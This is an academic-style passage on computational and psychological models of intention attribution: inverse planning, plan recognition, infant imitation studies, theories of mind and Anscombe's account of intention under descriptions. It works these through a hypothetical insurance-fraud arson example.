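Suppose the arsonist has either Bob's goal (the payment) or Carl's (the destruction of the car), both goals are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1. Lighting the fire is worth 8 under either goal, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. The arsonist therefore lights the fire with a probability of over 0.999 under either goal, and after seeing the fire the investigator should still give each goal a probability of 0.5.

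A witness then reports that the arsonist checked that the insurance policy was paid up before lighting the fire. Assume he thought there was a one-in-five chance it had lapsed, and that checking costs him 1 and renewing a lapsed policy costs another 1.

| First step | Value if he wants the payment | Value if he wants the car destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Light the fire at once | 6 | 8 |
| Check the policy first | 6.8 | 7 |
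| Leave the garage alone | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of checking first** | **0.69** | **0.27** |

Lighting the fire at once is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6 to someone with Bob's goal, because he gains nothing from the fire if the policy has lapsed. Checking first is worth 8 − 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.8. After he checks, the probability that he wants the payment is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.27), or 0.72. The fire that follows doesn't change this probability, since anyone with either goal would light it at that point.

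The result depends on β and on the prior probability of each goal. With a β of 3, the same check raises the probability that Bob's goal is insurance fraud to 0.95. If β is 1 but insurance fraud is three times as common as revenge, the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

None of this distinguishes Dana's reason from her twin's. The two women have the same utilities, so the formula gives every action the same probability for both. However long the investigator watches them, the odds between the two reasons don't change.

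### Using an ordinary planner to recognise plans

The observer has to work out what a sensible plan would be for every possible goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed in 2010 that an unmodified planner can do this. For each goal, it finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order, and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost determines the probability:

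Δ = cost(goal, with the observed actions) − cost(goal, without them)

P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

To get the two plans, they add a marker to the domain that becomes true once the observed actions have occurred in the right order. The planner then solves one problem in which the marker must be true at the end and another in which it must be false.

Their earlier method, from 2009, was too strict because it accepted a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it included the observed actions. In one of their examples, someone on a grid walks towards one of six goals. The route wanders slightly and is not part of a shortest path to any of them, so the earlier method rejects all six, while the newer one ranks them. After six steps, reaching goal A costs about 11.2 with the observed steps and 8.1 without them, a difference of roughly 3.2. For goal C the difference is only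 0.8, so with a β of 1 and equal priors, C is between seven and eight times as likely as A.

Ramírez and Geffner explain that comparing the cost of a plan that includes the observed actions with the cost of the best plan overall loses information. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. Three goals lie above it, one of them directly overhead. A shortest path to any of the three can begin with that move, so the comparison does not distinguish between them. But the move is better evidence for the goal directly overhead, because the only shortest path to it begins by going up, while shortest paths to the other two can also begin with a sideways move.

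The method has trouble with the insurance check because a classical planner has complete information and never needs to check anything. Suppose the fire costs 2, checking costs 1, and there is no other way to get the payment or destroy the car. Under either goal, checking and then burning the car costs 3 and just burning it costs 2, so the odds stay even. The designer can fix this by making confirmation of the policy a condition of payment. Every plan for the payment then includes the check, so the check has a probability of 1 under Bob's goal and still 0.27 under Carl's, which gives Bob's goal a probability of 0.79.

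The formula also uses only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half instead of one quarter.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six planning domains. In one, Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw half of the agent's actions, the method with an optimal planner placed the true goal among the most likely in every problem in all six domains, but it took an average of 1,423 seconds per problem in Block Words. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the method took 53 seconds in Block Words but placed the true word among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time. In four of the other five domains, the method with this faster planner placed the true goal among the most likely every time.

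### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested whether inverse planning predicts human judgements. Participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In the first experiment, the goals were marked A, B and C, and a wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they saw an alien reach its goal and predicted its route from a new starting place.

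The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule, according to which the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards. The figures are correlations with participants' average ratings:

| | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
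| A fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It did worse when an alien went around a wall instead of through a gap in it. The gap would have been the quicker way to B, so participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps led equally towards both, whereas the simple rule rated them about the same. If the alien then turned towards B, participants changed their minds immediately, but the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely.

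In the third experiment, some aliens repeatedly detoured through the same square from different starting points. Participants increasingly expected the next route to pass through that square. One small detour could be a mistake, but repeated detours from different places suggest that the alien wants to go to that square.

These results support inverse planning in general more than any particular account of what a goal is. The model with changing goals best explained the first two experiments, and the model with subgoals best explained the third. Baker and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for each experiment, and the best value of β for the best model was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. All the participants came from the subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and real actions are rarely as simple as moving through a maze.

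The changing-goal model does poorly on the commitment test because it gives the agent a fixed probability of switching goals after each action, whatever the reason. Under this model, Bob is as likely to give up his plan when he feels lazy as when the insurer cancels his policy.

Participants also knew from the start that the dots had goals. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) separates the question of whether an action has a goal from the question of which goal it has. To test for a goal, its model measures how efficient the movement is, and the model's ratings resembled human ones in experiments with more than 140 people. The paper deliberately excludes actions such as dancing or waving goodbye, where the movement itself is the point. An efficiency score would probably also miss someone drumming her fingers on a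 desk. The paper also excludes goals of keeping something as it is, such as following a person at a fixed distance.

Burger and Jara-Ettinger's *Mental inference* applies Bayesian inference to the more general question of what kind of mind an agent has. People think differently about the minds of babies, pets and wild animals, and an observer would expect different behaviour from each kind of mind.

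### Inferring beliefs along with goals

The aliens in the 2009 experiments behaved as if they could see the whole maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, present a model that infers an actor's beliefs, desires and perceptions together. For a case in which the observer knows what the actor could see, the rule becomes:

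P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the actor saw) × P(goal)

Suppose Alice moves her car on Wednesday and the garage burns down on Friday. If the arsonist looked inside first, he knew the car was gone. The fire was then worth −2 to someone with Carl's goal, so with a β of 1 such a person would light it with probability 0.12. Someone with Bob's goal would almost certainly have lit it. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the arsonist wanted to destroy the car falls from 0.5 to 0.11.

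If he didn't look inside, he may have thought the car was still there. Suppose the investigator is 90 per cent sure that he thought so. The probability of the fire under Carl's goal is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.91, and the probability that he wanted to destroy the car is 0.48. The same fire is stronger or weaker evidence of the arsonist's goal depending on what he saw. Inverting a planner accounts for this, which is an advantage over the intention quotient.

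### Why behaviour does not fix a utility function

Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who walks down the street, pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards the goal she had all along, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and an observer can always improve the fit by adding subgoals along the path.

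The same difficulty affects utilities. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied it as part of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If Bob always chooses the best option and lights a fire that costs him 2, the payment could be worth 3, 10 or 1,000 to him. He could also be indifferent to everything, including the cost of the fire, which would make lighting it as good as any other option. Allowing for mistakes helps a little. With a β of 1, an indifferent Bob would light the fire half the time, and a Bob who values the payment at 3 would light it 73 per cent of the time. But values of 10 and 1,000 both make the fire practically certain, so seeing him light it again would not show which is right.

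Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann are associated with a harder version of the problem, in which the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. The formula for choosing actions depends only on β multiplied by the value, so doubling every value and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. With the signs reversed, Bob hates receiving money, enjoys the cost of lighting fires, and reliably picks the option he likes least, but he behaves exactly as the ordinary Bob does.

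The usual reply is that observers have prior knowledge and can watch an agent in more than one situation. Varied situations do help with the first problem. If Bob lights the fire when it costs 9 but not when it costs 11, the payment is probably worth about 10 to him. An indifferent agent would be unlikely to produce that pattern by chance. The third maze experiment used different starting points in a similar way.

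Varied situations do not help with the second problem, because the reversed Bob behaves like the ordinary one in every situation. A preference for simple explanations does not exclude him either, since "always choose the worst option" is about as simple as "always choose the best". The observer has to assume in advance that agents usually try to get what they want. That assumption is reasonable for people, but the observer has less evidence for it when the agent is an unfamiliar program.

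### Generating goals during the inference

The calculations so far start with a list of possible goals. The investigator who considers only the payment and the car will never conclude that the arsonist wanted to destroy documents stored in the garage. A longer list is slower to use because the observer has to plan for every goal on it.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, propose a method that thinks of goals as it goes along. They tested it on a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell. After each action, their model does the following:

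1. It proposes a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using the statistics of English spelling.
2. It works out how someone spelling each new word would plan, and gives the word a weight according to how well it explains all the actions so far. The weight also corrects for how readily the model proposes that word.
3. It adjusts the weights of earlier guesses in light of the latest action.
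4. It samples from the guesses according to their weights, so that poor ones tend to disappear.

Suppose someone spelling a word with lettered blocks stacks "i" on "nk". "Pink" is a natural guess. If she then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because she would have to take the "t" off again to use the "p". Spelling alone would still suggest "pink", so rejecting it requires inverse planning.

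The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, each of whom guessed the words in eight of the 16 scenarios. People could add and remove guesses as they watched. The researchers scored how closely the model's guesses matched people's, from 0 when the two distributions had nothing in common to 1 when they were identical. The combined model scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept, and did best with only two. Exact inference over all 145 to 807 possible words scored 0.31. Guessing from spelling alone scored 0.30 to 0.32.

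The improvement is modest, and one half of the participants still resembled the other half more closely than the model did, with a score of 0.44. The researchers also excluded 175 of the 800 responses because those participants never changed their guesses or only added new ones. They regarded this as a failure to follow the instructions, but excluding these responses may make people look more willing to drop bad guesses than they are. Even the remaining participants held on to misleading early guesses longer than the model did when it kept many candidates.

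The reduction in computation is clearer than the improvement in fit, since tracking two guesses takes much less work than tracking 800. Spelling, though, is an unusually convenient source of guesses. In the garage example, the corresponding statistics would cover which actions tend to go together, such as checking a policy and making a claim. An observer relying on them would quickly guess fraud, but might never guess a motive they had not met before.

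### Building a model of the actor

The observer may also be wrong about how the actor represents the world. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind*, give the example of a program that manages a building and watches someone walk down a corridor. The program has information on which doors are locked, but the person may not. If she heads for a locked door without fetching the key, she probably believes it is unlocked.

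Their method lets the observer build a model of the actor from its own concepts. A candidate model consists of the actor's beliefs, her goal and a description of the actions available to her. The observer scores each candidate by how rational it makes her behaviour look:

rationality = exp(length of the shortest plan − length of the shortest plan that includes the observed actions)

The score is 1 if the observed actions belong to a shortest plan, and 0.14 if they make the plan two steps longer than necessary. The observer generates candidates at random, keeps those with high scores, and uses them to choose the next ones to try.

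Persiani and Hellström tested this on nine planning domains. The observer began with a partly wrong account of the actor's beliefs and had to choose among four possible goals. It identified the right goal 93 per cent of the time after seeing 30 per cent of the actions and 94 per cent after seeing 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But the observer and the actor used the same descriptions of actions, so the experiment tested whether the observer could cope with unknown beliefs and goals more than whether it could understand an actor with different concepts. The method also needed a stock of valid candidates at the start. Without one, it had difficulty with long sequences of actions.

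Underdetermination gets worse when the agent's beliefs are also unknown. If the garage burns after Alice has moved her car, the observer can explain the arson as rational by supposing that the arsonist wanted the car destroyed and wrongly believed it was inside. If the insurer had cancelled the policy, the observer can also suppose that the arsonist wanted the payment and didn't know about the cancellation. Both explanations get a rationality score of 1, so the observer needs evidence about what the arsonist knew, such as a letter from the insurer that he had already opened.

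An agent can also use this kind of reasoning to make its behaviour easier to understand. *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (Persiani, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves the main road to avoid a traffic jam. The passenger doesn't know about the jam, so he can't see why the car has turned. If the car works out which route he expects, it can tell him about the change before he has to ask.

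## How people use context and perspective to attribute intentions

Infants who cannot yet talk may judge an action by what the situation allowed. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp with her forehead. One group could see that her hands were free. For the other group, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants later got the lamp themselves, 69 per cent of the first group copied the head action, compared with 21 per cent of the second.

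The researchers reasoned that an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason for it, so the head may be worth trying. An adult with her hands full has no better option, but an infant with free hands can use them instead. If this is right, infants pass a simple version of the context test, because they interpret the same movement differently in different circumstances.

### What the head-touch experiment shows

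The conference version, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, gives more of the procedure. Twenty-seven infants saw the action three times and returned a week later. The researchers counted an attempt if an infant's head came within 10 cm of the lamp in the first 20 seconds. Of the 11 infants in the blanket group who did not copy the adult, six pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, so they had probably not forgotten what she did. (This version gives the rates as 75 and 27 per cent, but its own counts of infants match the later figures.)

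Every infant also pressed the lamp by hand, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had used their hands first. An infant who has just lit the lamp by hand has little practical reason to try a harder way. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely conceded that the original explanation risked being unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying counted as evidence that infants look for the rational action.

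They proposed that infants treat the adult as a teacher. If her hands are full when she touches the lamp with her head, the infant learns that contact turns it on. If her hands are free, the infant also learns an apparently arbitrary rule, that one uses the head to touch it. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with an adult who either spoke to the infant and made eye contact or ignored the infant. Infants copied the head touch more when her hands were free, but only if she communicated with them. They also copied much less when she stopped 2 cm short of the lamp and it stayed dark, so her attention was not enough without a visible result.

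Other psychologists think that infants do not assess the adult's reasons. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from her head. They let some infants get used to the blanket for five minutes before the demonstration, and 73 per cent of these infants copied her even though her hands were still occupied. They also tried to distract infants from an adult with free hands by putting red smileys on the table. Copying fell to 53 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eye movements of infants and adults and found no sign of distraction, which counts against this explanation.

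Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed an explanation based on posture instead. Infants usually steady themselves with their hands on the table when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. Infants did often copy an adult who kept her hands on the table, even though they were occupied holding two balls. But posture does not explain why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket.

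Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference in imitation between children who saw an adult with free hands and those who saw an adult with hands covered by a blanket, in two studies with 63 children. The adult did not shiver or mention being cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less clear.

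| Study | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues, adult communicates | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both studies | 46% | 46% |

Several laboratories have reproduced the original difference, but it seems to depend on how the adult behaves towards the infant, and the experiment alone is weak evidence that infants assess efficiency. Earlier experiments with animations are better evidence. In one, a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. After the experimenters removed the barrier, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took the direct path. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so they apparently expected the circle to take the direct path.

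### Goals without intentions

An infant can have this expectation without thinking that the circle has a mind. Butterfill, in *Goal Ascription*, explains how an observer could attribute a goal without attributing an intention. Suppose Ayesha and Beatrice each move an arm and break an egg, but only Ayesha's movement is directed at breaking it. The difference may be that Ayesha has an intention to break the egg, or a motor representation of breaking it. An observer who knows nothing about such states could still identify her goal by using some other relation between actions and outcomes. This relation would have to meet three conditions:

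1. It reliably holds when, and only when, the action is directed at the outcome.
2. Observers can easily detect it.
3. They can detect it without knowing anything about mental states.

Causation fails the first condition, since Beatrice's movement also caused the egg to break. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that an action is directed at an outcome if it is the most justifiable way to reach it, given the constraints of the situation. Judging this exactly would require detailed knowledge of how bodies move, but an infant could compare the lengths of two paths or count steps. Butterfill also considers requiring that the outcome be desirable, and a version in which an action is directed at an outcome if the observer's planning mechanism, given the task of producing the outcome, would plan that action.

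A goal in this sense is an outcome, whereas an intention is a state of the agent. Bob's fire on Friday can have the insurance payment as its goal even if Bob wasn't settled on the fire on Monday and wouldn't give it up if the insurer cancelled the policy. Bob and Carl are also hard to distinguish by their goals, because lighting the fire is an efficient way both to get the payment and to destroy the car. To tell them apart, the observer has to know which result each man finds desirable.

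### Three ways to predict what Max will do

An observer who considers only the actual situation will make mistakes about agents who misunderstand it. In the standard example, a boy called Max puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out, and someone moves it to another while he is away. Such an observer would expect Max to look in the second cupboard when he comes back, but Max will look in the first, because he believes the chocolate is still there.

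Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, defend *teleology*, the view that people ordinarily explain an action by the facts that count in favour of it. On this view, if you go to the cafeteria for lunch, your reason is the fact that you need food and the cafeteria has some, rather than your desire and belief. An observer must also consider what you can do. If you have just had a knee operation and cannot walk, she will not expect you in the cafeteria, though your hunger may give her a reason to bring you something.

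Pure teleology wrongly predicts that Max will look in the new cupboard, because the facts favour looking there. Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler therefore added *teleology-in-perspective*, in which the observer applies the same reasoning to the situation as Max has experienced it. On a rival account, *simulation theory*, the observer imagines being Max and decides what to do in his place.

| | Pure teleology | Teleology-in-perspective | Simulation |
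|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Having the chocolate would be good for Max, and it is in the new cupboard | List what Max was in a position to perceive, which does not include the move | Imagine being Max, wanting the chocolate and having left it in the old cupboard |
| Step 2 | Going to the new cupboard is the way to get it | If it were still in the old cupboard, he would have good reason to go there | Decide, in imagination, where to look |
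| Step 3 | Max is able to go there | Treat that as the reason Max takes himself to have | Notice the imagined decision and attribute it to Max |
| Prediction | New cupboard | Old cupboard | Old cupboard |

Children under about four usually choose the new cupboard, and older children choose the old one. Perner and colleagues take this as a sign that children begin with pure teleology and later learn to apply it from another person's perspective. The change concerns values as well as facts. In a game where children collected beads and could take them from each other, those who passed a test like Max's took beads from a rival two and a half times as often as those who failed. A pure teleologist cannot understand why a player would take a rival's beads, because it can't be objectively good both for the rival to fill her stack and for her to lose beads. Carl would puzzle such a child too, since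 destroying Alice's car is good only from his point of view. However, children improve at many things around age four, so the correlation does not prove that competing depends on perspective-taking.

Teleology-in-perspective and simulation give the same answer about Max, so distinguishing them requires a harder story. A mother keeps sweets on a high or a low shelf. Her tall son takes any sweets he finds to his room. Her small daughter takes any she finds to her own room, but she cannot reach the high shelf. One day the mother puts the sweets on the high shelf and her son takes them. He stoops on the way to his room, so his mother mistakes him for her daughter. Where does she think the sweets are?

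The right answer is the high shelf, but most children say the mother thinks the sweets are in the girl's room. They make the same mistake when asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead of the boy, and other experiments found that most children did not get this question right until about 14. Perner and colleagues argue that teleology-in-perspective predicts the connection between the two mistakes, because it requires the observer to reason about what would be true if the mother were right. A child who simulated the mother would simply think, "My daughter came, and she can't reach the top shelf." A simulation theorist can reply that imagining being the mother also requires the child to set aside what really happened, and that the child may fail to do this.

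Perner and colleagues also object that simulation requires introspection, because the observer has to notice her pretend decision before she can attribute it to someone else. This objection applies to one version of the theory, but the philosopher Robert Gordon has proposed another that doesn't require introspection.

### Bello's model

The cognitive scientist Paul Bello and his colleagues have tried to build perspective-taking into a program. In *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis attribute children's progress on tasks like Max's to general processes of attention and association. They use Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture that Nicholas Cassimatis designed. It can reason about several hypothetical situations, called worlds.

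The program predicts what Max will do by simulating him. It sets up a world in which it *is* Max and, by default, copies its own beliefs into that world. This saves work because Max shares most of them, such as that cupboards have doors and chocolate is good to eat. But the default also copies the chocolate's new location, so the program predicts, as three-year-olds typically do, that Max will look there. To answer correctly, it has to take into account that Max did not see the chocolate being moved, and block that belief. This design explains both why people can usually predict each other with little effort and why they tend to assume that others know what they know.

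Bello extended the approach in three papers. *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation* (Bello and Guarini, 2010) sketches a computational account of how some aspects of introspection relate to understanding other people. Bello's *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection* models evidence that another person's beliefs can influence an observer's own actions. In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), Bello and Selmer Bringsjord add *psychological distance*, the idea that people think more abstractly about what is remote from them, to explain intuitions about the self and responsibility. They describe their results as initial.

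These models make perspective part of the inference from the start, but someone must still specify which experiences Max missed and which of the observer's beliefs depend on them. That is easy with one bar of chocolate and two cupboards, but much harder when the agent's job, history or values differ from the observer's.

### What people count as intentional

When people attribute intentions, they judge whether someone acted on purpose as well as predict what she will do. In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied the ordinary concept of acting on purpose by asking people to rate described behaviours and to explain what "intentionally" means. They concluded that the concept has five components. To have an intention, an agent needs a *desire* for an outcome and a *belief* that the action will lead to it. To act intentionally, she needs the *intention* itself,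 the *skill* to carry it out and *awareness* of doing so.

Bridewell illustrates the last two conditions with two examples. In the first, a beginner at darts intends to hit the bullseye with every throw, but she hits it once and then misses widely twice. Her intention led to the hit, but most people would call it luck. In the second, Amelia means to give away an old coat but cannot find it, because her mother has already put it in the donation box. Amelia takes the box to the donation centre. She has done what she intended, but she did not donate the coat intentionally, because she did not know it was in the box.

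In 2003 Knobe published an experiment that is hard to reconcile with this list. He told people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company who hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Of the people who heard this story, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

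The chairman's goal, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories. He wants neither result, so on the 1997 account neither should be intentional. Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action, so they don't first decide whether an act was intentional and then whether to blame the agent.

There are at least four other explanations:

- *Blame distorts the judgement.* People are angry with the chairman, and this makes them more willing to say that he acted intentionally.
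- *People avoid a misleading answer.* "He did not harm it intentionally" could sound like an excuse, so they say that he did in order to hold him responsible.
- *Harm is a cost.* Edouard Machery proposed that people treat a cost that someone accepts for a benefit as intentional. He described a man who orders the largest smoothie although it has gone up by a dollar. Most people said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said that he intentionally got a free commemorative cup that came with it.
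- *Norms work differently in the two cases.* Richard Holton argued that to break a norm intentionally, it is enough to break it knowingly, whereas to follow one intentionally, a person has to be guided by it.

Blame is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nobody blames the man in Machery's smoothie case for paying an extra dollar. But Machery's own explanation has difficulty with the chairman, who does not care about the environment and so does not see the harm as a cost. It works only if the participants count the harm as a cost themselves. Holton's explanation fits the chairman better but the smoothie case less well, since there is no obvious norm against paying more for a drink. More than one process may therefore produce the pattern.

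The effect itself is robust. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories in many countries repeated published experiments, tested it on more than 7,000 people and found an effect at least as large as the original. Other researchers found a similar asymmetry in preschool children. But people are less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it *intentionally*, and the side-effects test concerns what someone intended. Many people would probably say that Bob destroyed Alice's car intentionally, and such cases fall under the legal category of oblique intent, but this does not mean that he lit the fire in order to destroy the car.

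### Are context and perspective just extra variables?

A defender of inverse planning can accept nearly all of this evidence and treat context and perspective as extra inputs to the same calculation. *The intentional stance as structure learning* (Dindo, Donnarumma and colleagues, 2015) describes both main kinds of probabilistic model, one that compares actions with optimal plans and one that reuses the observer's own resources, as simulation theorists suggest. Psychologists may therefore be disagreeing about how people perform the calculation.

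The head-touch experiment supports this reply. Suppose lighting the lamp has a value of 10 for the adult. Using her hand subtracts 1 from that value, using her head subtracts 4, and letting go of the blanket subtracts another 5. The observer initially thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she specifically wants to light the lamp with her head. With the same rule for imperfect choices as before and a β of 1, seeing her use her head raises that chance to 0.70 if her hands are free, but only to 0.11 if she is holding the blanket. A model that includes beliefs can also account for Max's behavior, once it is given the fact that he did not see the move.

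The model can do this only because the modeller has supplied the relevant facts. Someone had to work out that a blanket restricts the hands, that letting go of it would be unpleasant, and that "light the lamp with the head" is a possible goal. To account for the experiment by Király and colleagues, the model needs one more variable, for whether the adult is teaching. A modeller can add this variable now that the experiment has shown its effect, but without it the model would have made the same prediction whether or not the adult spoke to the infant.

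In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs similarly observes that systems for ethical reasoning assume someone has already supplied the relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. He imagines a robot that must not knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down someone else's tower, but it will drive through the tower if the operator just tells it to go forward, unless it has a rule connecting that movement with the tower's fall.

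Later versions of the robot also have to cope with lies. One version refuses to believe anything an operator tells it after he has given a forbidden order. This defeats a dishonest operator, but the robot becomes useless to an honest one who forgot which tower was whose. To distinguish them, it needs to find out three things:

- whether the operator knows the rule
- whether he realises what his command will do
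- whether, knowing both, he still wants the robot to obey

An inverse-planning model could include all three as variables, but it would need evidence about them. The obvious source is the operator, who may lie again.

The chairman wants only profit in both stories, so a correct inverse planner infers the same goal each time. It can match people's answers only if the modeller adds norms and a rule for how they affect people's use of the word "intentionally". That rule would describe how people talk about the chairman without changing what the model infers about his purpose. A designer therefore has to decide whether the program should report what an agent was trying to do or what people would say he did intentionally.

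Extra variables do not help with Dana either, because her situation and point of view are the same as her twin's.

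## One action under several descriptions

An onlooker could say that by starting the fire, Bob committed insurance fraud, destroyed Alice's car or sent smoke over the street. All three descriptions fit the same event, but Bob doesn't intend everything they mention. A representation of his intention has to capture which descriptions he acts under. A designer who wants a program to recognise intentions unaided also has to explain how it could arrive at a description that nobody gave it.

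### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps drinking water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison that is incurable by the time its effects show. The people in the house lead a state that is committing genocide. The poisoner hopes that better men will replace them, and he has told the man at the pump about the plan. The extracts in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, an online essay, include further details that have nothing to do with the plot. The man's muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow that looks like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. If he has joined the plot, he might answer questions about all this as follows:

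| Description | Answer to "Why are you doing that?" |
|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | "To pump water" |
| Pumping water | "To replenish the house's supply" |
| Replenishing the supply | "To poison the people inside" |
| Poisoning the people inside | "To bring better men to power" |
| Contracting certain muscles | "I didn't know I was" |
| Casting a shadow like a face | "I didn't know I was" |
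| Clicking out a rhythm | "I didn't know I was" |

Each of the first three answers supplies the next description, which produces what Anscombe called the A–D order. Each later description gives an intention with which the man does what the earlier ones describe, so he moves his arm with the intention of poisoning the household. The order stops at D because he hopes to bring better men to power but is not yet doing so. The last three descriptions are not in the order because he rejects the question "Why?" when it is asked about them.

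*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) explains that for Anscombe the man performs one action under a series of descriptions, and that he can equally be said to have one intention or several. Circumstances connect each description to the next. Moving his arm is pumping because his hand is on the handle, and replenishing the supply is poisoning the household because the source is contaminated. If someone cleaned the source overnight without telling him, he would no longer be poisoning anyone, but he would still be pumping with the intention of doing so.

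A causal model can represent this order with a variable for each description, since moving the handle raises the water and the water carries the poison. Other redescriptions are harder to represent this way. Anscombe imagined a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is neither an effect of sawing the plank nor a further thing he does, so an arrow from one to the other would be wrong. The modeller needs a variable for the plank's owner and must leave it out of the man's own model.

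Knowing that a description fits an action does not make the action intentional under that description. Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so if it is true, the poisoning is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car for Bob. But saying it doesn't make it true. Bridewell points out that if someone knocked over a cup every time she reached for a book, we might suspect her of using the book as an excuse. Similarly, if the man walked past a clean well every morning to reach the poisoned one, his job would not explain his choice.

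Anscombe's question distinguishes Dana from her twin, which most of the formal representations failed to do. Dana would answer "for the payment" and her twin "to destroy the car", although their beliefs and desires are the same. The method relies on the agent's own answer, so it depends on her being honest and knowing her reasons.

### Louis and his uncle

Ward and colleagues give the name Louis to Chisholm's driver, who was on his way to kill his uncle when nerves made him run the man over without recognising him. They draw two diagrams, one of the world as Louis sees it and one of the world as it is. Suppose that his uncle's death is worth 10 to Louis and a stranger's death is worth −15:

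| | Louis's model | The world |
|---|---|---|
| People | An uncle at home and a pedestrian in the road | One man in the road |
| Result of the crash | The pedestrian dies and the uncle lives | The uncle dies |
| Path from the crash to something Louis wants | None | Through the uncle's death |

A formal model gets the case right if it represents the one man twice, as Louis's uncle and as the pedestrian. In Louis's diagram, the crash has no effect on his uncle, so he does not intend to kill his uncle by crashing. He also does not intend to kill the pedestrian, whose death he wants to avoid. Suppose the modeller instead used a single variable for the man's death and treated the crash as a decision. If the death were guaranteed, driving safely would be as good for Louis as crashing, so the definition would wrongly imply that he intended to kill his uncle by crashing.

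Louis is wrong about who is in the road and also loses control, whereas Oedipus makes the same kind of mistake but stays in control. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone like Oedipus strikes a person intentionally and strikes his father unintentionally, with a single blow. The model needs only two items to produce this result.

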